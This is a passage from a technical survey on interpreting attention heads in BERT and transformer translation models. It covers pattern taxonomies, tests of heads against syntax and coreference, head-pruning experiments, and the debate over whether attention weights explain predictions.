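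The vertical class was easier to interpret. Kovaleva and colleagues found that its stripes fell mainly on [CLS] in early layers and [SEP] in later ones, as Clark and colleagues had found without fine-tuning. They had also expected some stripes on nouns, verbs or negation words that mattered for a task. Some heads gave such words more weight after fine-tuning, but that weight was negligible compared with the weight on [CLS] and [SEP]. Fine-tuning changed the maps most in the last two layers on every task except QQP, so the patterns in lower layers probably come more from pre-training.

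The block class has two definitions. One is attention within each sentence. The other, which the same researchers give in a blog summary that TOPBOTS republished, is roughly uniform attention to all tokens in the sequence. The two are nearly equivalent for a single sentence. For two sentences, the first gives two separate squares on the attention map, while the second fills the whole map and matches what Clark and colleagues called broad attention. This makes it hard to compare the block class's share with results from other papers.

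### Patterns in translation models

Some of the most specific patterns came from the encoders of translation models. Like BERT, these encoders are transformers that use context on both sides of a token, but they are trained on a different task.

In *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, Mareček and Rosa (2019) inspected encoders with 96 heads, using ten sentences for each of six language pairs. A head usually showed the same pattern in every sentence. Some heads produced diagonal patterns, and one or two attended to all occurrences of the same word piece, such as every "of".

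The most common pattern, found in about two thirds of heads, was called a balustrade. Several neighbouring tokens all attend to one token, which forms a short vertical bar in the attention matrix, and the next few tokens attend to another. The bars usually lie along the diagonal, like the posts of a staircase railing. Tokens in long bars often attended to a punctuation mark or a conjunction, and many bars covered a phrase, such as a noun with its article.

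Mareček and Rosa found no clear pattern in about a fifth of the heads. Kovaleva and colleagues classified a much larger share of BERT's attention maps as heterogeneous, but the two figures are not comparable because each depends on which patterns the researchers listed. Kovaleva's group had no class for balustrades, so their classifier might have put such maps under heterogeneous.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the 48-head encoders of models that translated English into Russian, German or French. Among the heads that seemed important for the output, they found three roles: attending to particular relative positions, following particular grammatical links, and attending to rare words.

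Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, whereas Clark and colleagues averaged the weights. A head that always gave 0.4 to the previous token and less to every other token would be positional by the first measure but would not be among the nine heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT. In practice, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8 in every positional head that Voita and colleagues found.

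The rare-word head was in the first layer of every model trained for the study. In the model for film subtitles, it attended most to the rarest token in 66% of sentences, and to one of the two rarest in 83%. These figures exclude sentences whose rarest token was among the 500 most common. In models trained on a more varied collection of texts, the head attended most to one of the two rarest tokens more than half the time.

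In an attention map, this head produces a vertical stripe whose position changes with the sentence. Someone who saw only the shape might group it with heads that attend to [SEP]. Recognising its role requires comparing the stripe's position with word frequencies.

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, made patterns easier to see by changing how heads compute their weights. The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every map contains some faint attention everywhere. They replaced it with a function called α-entmax:

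a_j = max(0, (α − 1) z_j − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

Here z_j is the score for token j that would otherwise go into the softmax, and τ is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. As α approaches 1 the function becomes the softmax, and larger values of α give more zeros. For the word "bark" in the earlier toy example, the weights would be:

| Token | Score | Softmax | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
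| [CLS] | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| dogs | 2 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1 |
| bark | 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |
| [SEP] | 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |

Each head in the new model learned its own α between 1 and 2. The model scored 26.9 on English–German translation in BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations), compared with 26.0 for the softmax model. Its positional heads were also slightly sharper. Four heads attended to the previous token, with a median average weight of 95.9% on it, compared with three heads and a median of 93.5% in the softmax model.

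One head in the first layer merged the pieces of split words. It usually attended to the current token, but when that token was part of a longer word, the head often spread its attention over two or three of the pieces. Its attention map has a main diagonal with small squares at the split words. The head kept 99.09% of its attention within the current word, but this is weak evidence of merging, since a head that attended only to the current token would score 100%. A better measure is the largest weight that any piece gives to the rest of its word. Two heads in the new model scored 88.5% and 89.8% on this measure, while none in the softmax model exceeded 80%.

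Another first-layer head put an average of 99.5% of its attention on the question mark when the current token was a word such as "what" in a question. In one example where "what" occurred in a statement, the head did not attend strongly to the end of the sentence. The softmax model had a similar head, with an average of 98.5%, so this behaviour did not depend on the new function. The pattern appears in a map as one bright cell, which is easy to miss when looking for large shapes.

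### The same patterns in newer models

Researchers still find many of these shapes by inspection. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) shows vertical lines, diagonals and squares that recur at different sizes, sometimes with several shapes in one attention map. Its squares look distinctly different from earlier examples that fit the same description, so the paper calls for a more detailed taxonomy.

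Attention to the first token is now called the attention sink. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured it in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 as the average weight that all tokens give to the marker at the start of the text. In the toy map for "[CLS] dogs bark [SEP]", this is the average of the first column, (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.07 + 0.09)/4, or about 0.15. The heads with high scores were concentrated in the deeper layers.

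*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses rules to sort attention heads into six classes. Heads in the first five classes attend to the previous token, the first token, the current token, an earlier copy of the current token, and tokens two to five places back, respectively. Heads in the sixth class, called induction heads, attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is another "A", an induction head attends to "B".

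The paper assigns each head to the class with the highest ratio of actual to evenly spread attention, provided that the ratio is above 30. For a single target token, passing this threshold under the printed formula takes an attention weight of about 24% in a 128-token input but only 3% in a 1,024-token input. The paper also reports ratios in the millions for some heads. The formula can produce such ratios only if the input has millions of tokens, so the actual calculation probably used a different baseline.

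### Names, models and rules compared

Different papers often use different names for the same behaviour, and sometimes use one name for several behaviours.

| What a token attends to | Names in the papers |
|---|---|
| The previous or next token | Previous or next word (Vig); diagonal (Kovaleva and colleagues); parallel diagonal (Mareček and Rosa); positional (Voita and colleagues, Correia and colleagues) |
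| Itself | Diagonal (Mareček and Rosa); positional with offset 0 (Correia and colleagues) |
| [CLS] or [SEP] | Delimiter tokens (Vig); separator tokens, for [SEP] (Clark and colleagues); vertical (Kovaleva and colleagues) |
| The first token in a decoder-only model | Null attention (Vig and Belinkov); sink (Sok and colleagues) |
| Many tokens about equally | Broad attention (Clark and colleagues); block, in the blog summary (TOPBOTS) |
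| Tokens in the same sentence | Within-sentence (Vig); block (Kovaleva and colleagues) |
| The same or a related word | Identical or related words (Vig); equal or similar subwords (Mareček and Rosa) |
| One token shared by a run of neighbours | Balustrade (Mareček and Rosa) |
| The rarest word | Rare words (Voita and colleagues) |
| Other pieces of the same word | BPE-merging, after a method for splitting words (Correia and colleagues) |
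| A question mark, from a question word | Interrogation (Correia and colleagues) |
| No recognised target | Heterogeneous (Kovaleva and colleagues); the rest (Mareček and Rosa) |

The models, texts and rules behind these names also differ:

| Source | Model | Data | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig | BERT-base | One sentence pair shown, others tried | Judgement by eye |
| Mareček and Rosa | Translation encoders, 96 heads | Ten sentences per language pair | Judgement by eye |
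| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | 1,000 Wikipedia segments | Average weight per position or token type; entropy |
| Vig and Belinkov | GPT-2 small | 10,000 Wikipedia sentences | Share on the first token; variability |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base, fine-tuned | About 400 labelled maps, then up to 1,000 examples per task | Image classifier trained on hand labels |
| Voita and colleagues | Translation encoders, 48 heads | Translation corpora, including film subtitles | Largest weight on one neighbouring position at least 90% of the time; share of sentences for rare words |
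| Correia and colleagues | Translation models with softmax or α-entmax | English–German translation corpus | Inspection, then average weight on the expected tokens |
| Sok and colleagues | Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 | Multiple-choice questions | Average weight on the starting marker |

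## Attention heads scored against grammar and coreference

Clark and colleagues tested whether attention heads in BERT-base follow grammar, which the shape of an attention map does not show. They used a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with dependency trees. When one word depends on another, linguists call the second word the "head", but this section uses "parent" to avoid confusion with attention heads.

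### Scoring a head on one sentence

The method treats each attention head as a parser that needs no training. For each word, the prediction is the other word that receives the most attention from it, excluding [CLS] and [SEP]. BERT's tokenizer had split about 8% of the words into pieces. Clark and colleagues summed the attention to a split word's pieces and averaged the attention from them, so the attention from each word still sums to 1.

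In "Anna read the long letter", "read" is the parent of its subject, "Anna", and of its direct object, "letter". "Letter" is the parent of "the" and "long". Here are invented weights for one head:

| From ↓ to → | Anna | read | the | long | letter | [CLS] and [SEP] | Prediction | Correct parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.80 | read | read |
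| the | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.76 | long | letter |
| long | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.84 | the | letter |
| letter | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 | read | read |

The head gets two of the four parents right. A baseline that always picks the next word also gets two right, those of "Anna" and "long", so the head is no better than the baseline as a general parser.

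The head does better on the direct object. The baseline for a single relation always picks the word at a fixed distance, chosen to work best for that relation. For direct objects in Clark and colleagues' data, that was two words to the left. This correctly gives "read" for "letter" in "read the letter", but it gives "the" in the example, where the head correctly picks "read".

The score does not measure how large the weights are. The weight from "Anna" to "read" is only 0.10, but it counts as much as the 0.70 from "letter". The score for direct objects also covers only words that are direct objects, so linking other nouns to verbs as well does not lower a head's score.

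### Results for BERT-base

Clark and colleagues scored all 144 heads on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank. They tested attention from a word to its parent and from the parent to the word, and reported the best head for each relation. Head 8-10 is the tenth head in layer 8.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-distance baseline | Minimum accuracy where the baseline fails |
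|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" in "the letter") | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78 |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" in "was sold") | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 71 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | 64 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 24 |
| Adjective | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 23 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("stock market") | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 |
| All relations | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 11 |

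The last column is calculated from the two before it and helps to separate grammar from adjacency. For determiners, the baseline gets 51.7% right and head 8-11 gets 94.3%. Even if the head gets all of the baseline's correct determiners right too, its other 42.6 points must come from the 48.3% that the baseline gets wrong, so it is right on at least 88% of those. Attending to a fixed position cannot explain this, though a simple rule such as "attend to the next noun" might explain much of it.

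For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scores 70.4%, but a head that always attended to the next word would score 70.2%, so the result is almost no evidence that the best head tracks this relation. The evidence for subjects is also much weaker than it looks from the 58.5% accuracy.

Kovaleva and colleagues also could not tell whether heads were tracking grammar or adjacency, because their candidate heads for subject links and for links between pronouns and nouns had diagonal attention maps, which show attention to neighboring tokens.

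Some attention heads also match more than one relation. Head 4-10 is the best head for three relations in the table and for ordinary auxiliaries. *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) found that adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners shared heads, which tended to attend to the main word of a phrase.

### Picking the best of many heads

With 144 heads and two directions, each relation has 288 scores, and the highest is likely to be partly due to luck. Suppose every score has a true value of 50% and the errors are independent. The highest score will typically be about 70% if the relation occurs 50 times in the test data, but about 52% if it occurs 5,000 times. Choosing the highest score is therefore mainly a problem for rare relations and small differences.

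Clark and colleagues do not mention using separate sentences to choose the heads. Limisiewicz and colleagues did use separate data. They chose heads on 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament and tested them on another treebank. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, scored the 384 heads of BERT-large without a separate selection set. The table gives the accuracy of the best single head, with the baseline in brackets:

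| Relation | Clark and colleagues, BERT-base | Htut and colleagues, BERT-large | Limisiewicz and colleagues, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 (51.7) | 96.3 (56.7) | 95.2 (56.5) |
| Direct object | 86.8 (40.0) | 86.4 (40.5) | 84.9 (39.2) |
| Subject | 58.5 (45.5) | 60.7 (40.4) | 62.7 (45.8) |
| Adjective | 75.6 (68.3) | 84.0 (78.7) | 90.6 (78.3) |

The heads for determiners and direct objects scored about as well when the researchers selected them using other text, so luck does not explain those results. The columns are not strictly comparable because Htut and colleagues ignored the direction of links, and Limisiewicz and colleagues changed some annotations to suit BERT, for example by making "is" the main word of "cat is an animal".

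Results for rare relations are less reliable. Htut and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on language inference raised the best accuracy for clauses that act as subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. All of their percentages for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test set had only 27 such clauses. If so, the best score among the 384 heads rose by four clauses.

### A head for coreference

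Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on coreference. When an expression referred to something already mentioned, they checked whether its main word attended most to the main word of an earlier mention of it. The best head, 5-4, performed almost as well as a system of hand-written rules.

| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest expression | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
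| Nearest expression with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| Hand-written rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |

The head's task was harder in one way, because it chose among all the words while the other methods chose only among marked expressions. Matching identical words could account for much of its score, but by the same reasoning as for determiners, the head must be right in at least 27% of the cases where word matching fails.

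The test left out expressions that do not refer back to anything, so it does not show whether the head can recognise them. Clark and colleagues also cut the documents to 128 tokens, which removed the links between the most distant expressions.

### The frame-semantics test

Besides grammatical relations and coreference, annotators have marked the participants in a situation, such as the buyer and the goods in a sale. Kovaleva and colleagues used FrameNet, a database of sentences marked this way, to look for heads that link a word such as "sell" to these participants.

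They excluded links between words less than two tokens apart to reduce the influence of adjacency. They also excluded sentences of more than 12 tokens, because these were likely to contain other situations that the annotators had not marked. This left 473 sentences. For each head, they took the largest attention weight between the linked words in a sentence and averaged it over all the sentences.

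Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave a high weight to attention from "agitated" to "he". Kovaleva and colleagues called this limited evidence, and it may be weaker than that. They noted that both averages were above the 99th percentile for all heads, but one or two of 144 heads would pass this threshold whatever they attended to. The study also had no baseline for unrelated words at the same distance. Disabling either head did not lower the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT.

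### A probe on all the attention maps

If different heads follow different relations, a fair test of BERT's attention should combine them. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that estimates the probability that word i is the parent of word j:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σ_k [ w_k a_k(i, j) + u_k a_k(j, i) ] )

Here a_k(i, j) is the attention weight from word i to word j in head k. The probe learns two numbers for each head, w_k and u_k, one for each direction, for a total of 288. A head that reliably links words to their parents gets a large number.

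This probe must use each head in the same way for every word. A second version sets w_k and u_k according to the GloVe vectors of the two words. If the words are "the" and "cat", for example, it can rely almost entirely on head 8-11, the best head for determiners.

The scores are the percentage of words for which each method finds the correct parent, known as the unlabelled attachment score:

| Input to the probe | Score |
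|---|---|
| None (always pick the next word) | 26 |
| Attention from a randomly initialised BERT, with word vectors | 30 |
| Word vectors and the distance between the words | 58 |
| Attention only | 61 |
| Attention and word vectors | 77 |

Attention alone scores 61, only 3 points more than word vectors and distances. A parser without access to BERT can therefore do nearly as well by learning which words tend to go together and how far apart they usually are. This makes the score weak evidence that attention contains grammar beyond these regularities.

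The 19-point difference between 58 and 77 is better evidence, because both probes use word vectors and only one uses attention. Some of the difference could still come from the probes' different designs, and Clark and colleagues did not run a control task with random parents. The comparison with the randomly initialised model is less useful than it looks, because the word vectors in that probe only decide how much weight each head gets, so they can't help much if no head is informative.

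Clark and colleagues also compared the 77 with a score of 80 for Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and suggested that BERT's hidden states contain little syntactic information that its attention lacks. They acknowledged that the scores were not directly comparable, because the structural probe used a single layer and did not have to predict the direction of a link.

### Trees from attention maps

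Linking each word to the word it attends to most may not produce a tree. In the toy example, "the" and "long" link to each other, which makes a loop. A maximum spanning tree algorithm instead finds the tree with the highest total weight. It would link "the" to "letter" and "long" to "the", with a combined weight of 0.14, compared with 0.13 for the next best way to break the loop. Three of the resulting tree's four links are correct.

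Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, did this for every head in seven translation encoders. They gave the algorithm the correct main word of each sentence. The best of the 336 heads scored 38.9, compared with 35.1 for linking each word to the next and 10.1 for random weights. A supervised parser scored 88.2. The better trees mostly linked neighbouring words, so these results show little sign of grammar beyond adjacency.

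Htut and colleagues got similar results for BERT-large and RoBERTa. They concluded that some heads follow particular relations but that no single head parses whole sentences, which agrees with Clark and colleagues' score of 34.5 for the best single head. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Htut and colleagues doubted that attention weights reveal much of BERT's knowledge of syntax, but they did not combine heads.

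Combining heads raises scores substantially, even without a trained probe. Limisiewicz and colleagues averaged up to four heads for each relation and direction, then built trees from the averages. The trees scored 37.4 with one head for each, barely above the baseline of 35.5, and 52.0 with up to four, using 48 different heads in total. They used treebank data only to choose the heads, and choosing them on 20 sentences still gave 43.6.

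Combining heads improves accuracy partly because different heads can cover different distances within the same relation. Head 3-9 linked adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, while head 7-10 covered longer links, as in "a stable, green economy". For subjects, accuracy rose from 62.7% with one head to 76.0% with four. The attention maps therefore contain more information about subjects than the low single-head scores indicate.

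In a preliminary study, *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, Mareček and Rosa (2018) averaged all the attention heads of a translation encoder and built phrase trees for 42 sentences. They noticed similarities to standard trees but did not score the match.

Their later study used balustrades, the runs of neighbouring tokens that all attend to one token. Mareček and Rosa treated each run as a possible phrase, added up the evidence from all 96 heads and searched for the best tree of nested phrases. The results come from 1,000 sentences per language, as F1 scores against the output of an automatic parser:

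| Language | Trees from attention | Best balanced tree | Randomly initialised encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.6–32.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| German | 42.6–43.6 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| French | 41.9–44.2 | 31.3 | 25.3 |

No part of this method was trained or tuned on annotated trees, so the improvement must come from the attention maps. But the baselines were balanced trees, which split a sentence roughly in half. Mareček and Rosa noted that the English parse trees branch strongly to the right, so a right-branching tree would have been a harder baseline for English.

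Using only the most helpful heads raised the scores by another 3 to 10 points. Mareček and Rosa warned that these gains were probably inflated because they had chosen the heads using 100 of the test sentences. On average, a third of the chosen heads came from the first layer, where the attention patterns are mostly diagonals and short runs, so local attention contributed a good deal.

### Languages with a different word order

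It is hard to separate the effects of grammar from those of adjacency in English, and Kovaleva and colleagues recommended testing languages that put the verb last. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested multilingual BERT on 18 languages, including Hindi, where an object often stands between the subject and the verb.

A baseline that always picks the word at the best fixed distance finds 39% of subject links in English but only 10% in Hindi. Head 3-9 in multilingual BERT finds 60% in English and 52% in Hindi, so in Hindi it must find at least 47% of the links that the baseline misses. The Hindi result is better evidence for a subject head than any of the English results, because attention to a fixed position explains so little of the score.

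Whole trees give a less consistent picture. Limisiewicz and colleagues also tested multilingual BERT, and the two studies disagree considerably on some languages. Baselines are in brackets:

| Language | Ravishankar and colleagues | Limisiewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 47 (36) | 51.0 (35.5) |
| Czech | 53 (40) | 40.1 (34.0) |
| French | 41 (40) | 48.3 (34.7) |
| Japanese | 45 (43) | 39.0 (35.9) |
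| Turkish | 55 (52) | 29.3 (38.8) |
| Korean | 64 (55) | 28.8 (49.3) |

Ravishankar and colleagues used the single head that scored best on the test sentences for each language, and they ignored the direction of links. Limisiewicz and colleagues combined heads chosen on other treebanks. Choosing heads this way probably matters a lot for Korean, because the available treebanks follow different annotation rules. Ravishankar and colleagues left Korean out of one of their comparisons for that reason. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggested that their low scores for verb-final languages might instead reflect the small amount of text in those languages in BERT's training data.

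Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the model as a parser, and the best head's score rose from 47 to 71 in English and from 53 to 78 in Czech, but only from 41 to 45 in French. So attention maps can represent trees quite directly when the model is trained to parse, though these scores come from the same sentences it was fine-tuned on.

### Newer models

*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes it as amply demonstrated that some attention heads in language and translation models follow syntactic relations. Four of the five studies it cites for this, including Raganato and Tiedemann's, date from 2018 or 2019. The claim holds for some relations in BERT, but it should not be taken to cover every relation or whole syntax trees.

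Decoder-only models need a modified test because a token cannot attend to later tokens, and an English subject usually comes before its verb. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) cites 2021 work by Ryu and Lewis, which found four heads in GPT-2 that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) looked for syntax-sensitive heads in Llama 3, Aya Expanse and mGPT without using a treebank. It replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output from another run and measured how next-token probabilities changed. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, single heads strongly influenced the syntactic structure of a translation, while in mGPT the effect was more spread out.

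## Experiments that switch off heads or test what attention weights do

Head 8-10 of BERT-base links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, but that score does not show whether BERT's output depends on the head. To find out, researchers disabled heads and measured how much worse the model performed. Others studied whether a large attention weight means a large effect on the output.

### Three ways to disable a head

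In the toy head for "[CLS] dogs bark [SEP]", the attention weights from "bark" are 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20. Suppose each token's value in this head is a single number: 0 for [CLS], 4 for "dogs", 2 for "bark" and 0 for [SEP]. The head's output for "bark" is then 0.53 × 4 + 0.20 × 2 = 2.52.

The simplest way to disable the head is to replace this output with zero. The experimenter can also make the head's weights uniform, so that each of the L tokens gets a weight of 1/L and the output is the plain average of the contributions, which is 1.5 here. A third method is to multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Further training then sets the gates, and a gate set to 0 has the same effect as replacing the output with zero.

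Zeroing a head's output tests whether the model depends on the head at all, while making its attention weights uniform tests only whether the model depends on the pattern the head has learned. Uniform weights change almost nothing in a head that already spreads its attention evenly, however important its output is. In a head that gives nearly all its weight to [SEP], they may add content from other words that the head normally leaves out.

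### Removing one head, one layer or many heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed attention heads in a large English–French translation model and in BERT-base fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a language inference dataset, without retraining either model. They removed the 96 self-attention heads in the translation encoder one at a time. The BLEU score changed significantly (p < 0.01) for only eight heads, and for four of those it rose. The largest drop was 0.53 points, from 36.05 with all heads in place. Chance would produce about one significant result in 96 tests, so some of these heads do matter, but only slightly. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed one at a time with little effect.

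Michel and his co-authors then removed all but the best head in a layer. BERT lost at most 0.96 points of accuracy, and the change was not significant in any of its 12 layers. The translation model was less robust, losing 13.56 BLEU when they kept only one head in the last layer of encoder–decoder attention, which lets the decoder use the source sentence.

In these tests, the rest of the model was intact. To remove heads from all layers together, Michel and colleagues first ranked them by an importance score:

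I_h = average of |∂ℒ/∂ξ_h| over many inputs

Here ξ_h is a number that multiplies the output of head h, and ℒ is the model's loss. The score is high if a small change in ξ_h would change the loss a lot. They removed the lowest-ranked heads in steps of 10%. Performance dropped sharply only when more than 20% of the heads were removed from the translation model, or more than 40% from BERT. For BERT fine-tuned on other tasks, the limit was 50% or 60%.

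Voita and colleagues removed a much larger share with gates. They started from a trained translation model and continued training its encoder with the objective

ℒ + λ Σ_h (1 − P(g_h = 0))

where g_h is the gate of head h and P(g_h = 0) is the probability that it is closed. The sum is the expected number of open gates, so a larger λ closes more of them. The gates are random during training, but almost all of them ended up either fully open or fully closed.

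An English–Russian translation model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its original score with only 10 of its 48 encoder heads. On film subtitles, keeping only four heads lowered the score by just 0.25 BLEU. Heads with recognisable roles tended to remain. A subtitle model with 17 encoder heads still had positional heads, a rare-word head and heads for each of the grammatical links that the researchers had identified.

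But the original model may have used the 38 heads that were removed. The encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over some of their work. Voita and colleagues observed this when positional heads began to follow grammatical links as well. They kept the decoder fixed in this experiment so that it could not take over the work instead.

In another experiment, they put gates on all three types of attention and compared the pruned models with new ones that had the same heads from the start. The full English–Russian model, with 144 heads, had a BLEU score of 29.6. The smaller models scored as follows:

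| Heads left in total | BLEU, trained from scratch | BLEU, pruned after training | Advantage of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 29.47 | 29.62 | 0.15 |
| 58 | 28.95 | 29.36 | 0.41 |
| 36 | 28.56 | 29.06 | 0.50 |
| 26 | 28.41 | 28.90 | 0.49 |

The pruned models did better in every row, by up to half a point. Having many heads may therefore help a model learn useful roles, even if it can later do without most of those heads.

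### When disabling a head improves the score

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT-base models fine-tuned on seven tasks by making their attention weights uniform. Every task had at least one head that raised the score when disabled. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, which rates how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on MRPC, which tests paraphrase recognition. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a small language inference dataset. On two larger datasets, QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer could lower the score by up to 0.2 points.

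The 1.2-point gain on MRPC is weak evidence that the head switched off was harmful. The MRPC validation set has 408 sentence pairs, so 1.2 points of accuracy is about five pairs, and this was the best result among 144 heads. Kovaleva and colleagues do not mention checking the gain on other data. The 3.2-point gain on RTE from switching off a layer is harder to dismiss because it was the best of only 12 layers, but RTE was the smallest of the seven datasets.

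On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head also raised the score on average, which picking the best head cannot explain. But all of these comparisons use the same baseline for each task, so the fine-tuned model may have scored a little low on that validation set.

BERT did not need the two heads from the frame-semantics test, but two other heads mattered for both STS-B and RTE. Kovaleva and colleagues inspected the attention maps of these two heads and found that they assigned high weights to words that occurred in both sentences. Comparing sentences word by word is a sensible strategy for these tasks, so here the attention pattern and the ablation support the same interpretation. The researchers found no similar explanation for the heads that mattered for other tasks.

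### Why a removable head may still be in use

Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score of the right answer, and the model needs a score of at least 2 to choose it. Removing either head leaves the model's choice unchanged, but removing both makes it fail. An experimenter who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither is needed, although the model uses both on every input.

Michel and colleagues' results fit this picture. BERT's performance on MultiNLI collapsed after they removed 40% of its heads, which would not have happened if most heads were idle. They therefore called the heads they could remove "redundant given the rest of the model". Disabling groups of similar heads together, as some clustering studies do, is one way to account for this redundancy.

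Average scores can also hide a head that matters only occasionally. If a head matters for 1% of inputs and removing it changes half of those answers from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites recent work that used learned gates over heads and found that the same head can help in one context and interfere in another.

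Some redundancy may come from giving a model more heads than its task requires. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studied a simplified mathematical model in which the relevant information has F hidden features. When the model had H heads, roughly H − F of them could be removed after training, leaving about one head per feature. Language has no known number of such features, so this result does not predict how many heads BERT needs.

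Michel and colleagues found that the heads in a small translation model were about equally useful early in training and became less equal later. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth epoch on, the researchers could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score.

Clark and colleagues suggested, based on the pruning results, that there may be little to explain about some heads because they hardly affect performance. This is plausible for heads that can be removed together, without further training, with little effect on performance across varied data. Tests that remove only one head at a time are not enough to show it.

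### The dispute over explanations

A separate debate concerned whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient or the change in the output after deleting the word. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4, for instance, means the rankings agree on about 70% of pairs.

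The average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks for recurrent networks, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler model that processed each word separately. The difference makes sense because a recurrent network's vector at one position already contains information from other words. Vectors in BERT's upper layers do too, so the same concern applies to the attention weights there.

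Jain and Wallace also argued that very different weights should produce a different prediction. In a negative film review, their model gave a high weight to "waste". When they constructed alternative weights that highlighted "was" instead, the predicted probability of a positive review was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They reasoned that if both sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can show which word was responsible.

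In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers. They found that larger weights sometimes had larger effects on the output, but gradients often predicted these effects better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of inputs but is not a fail-safe indicator.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of attention with other importance measures but objected to how Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights. Their search detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and looked for a new set for each input, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. The search was also easy, because a two-way classifier outputs a single number and an average film review in the data has 179 weights to adjust. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that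 a second explanation does not make the first one false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposed several tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One replaced the learned weights with uniform ones during training, to check whether a task needed attention at all. On two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than one point, so those datasets could not show whether attention explains predictions.

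Another test trained a complete adversarial model to match the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. It found such models for all four remaining tasks, but their weights could not differ from the original's as much as those Jain and Wallace had found for individual inputs.

The most informative test transferred attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores:

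| Task | Uniform weights | Weights the simple network learned | Weights from the original model | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 40.4 | 69.9 | 75.3 | 50.3 |
| Type of anaemia | 87.3 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 81.2 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 59.2 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 86.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 70.0 |

The original model's weights beat both uniform weights and those the simple network learned by itself. The adversary's weights were much worse, except on the anaemia task. On film reviews, the adversary scored 90.5 with its own network, but the simple network scored only 70.0 with the adversary's weights. This is good evidence that ordinary training produces weights that contain information about which words matter.

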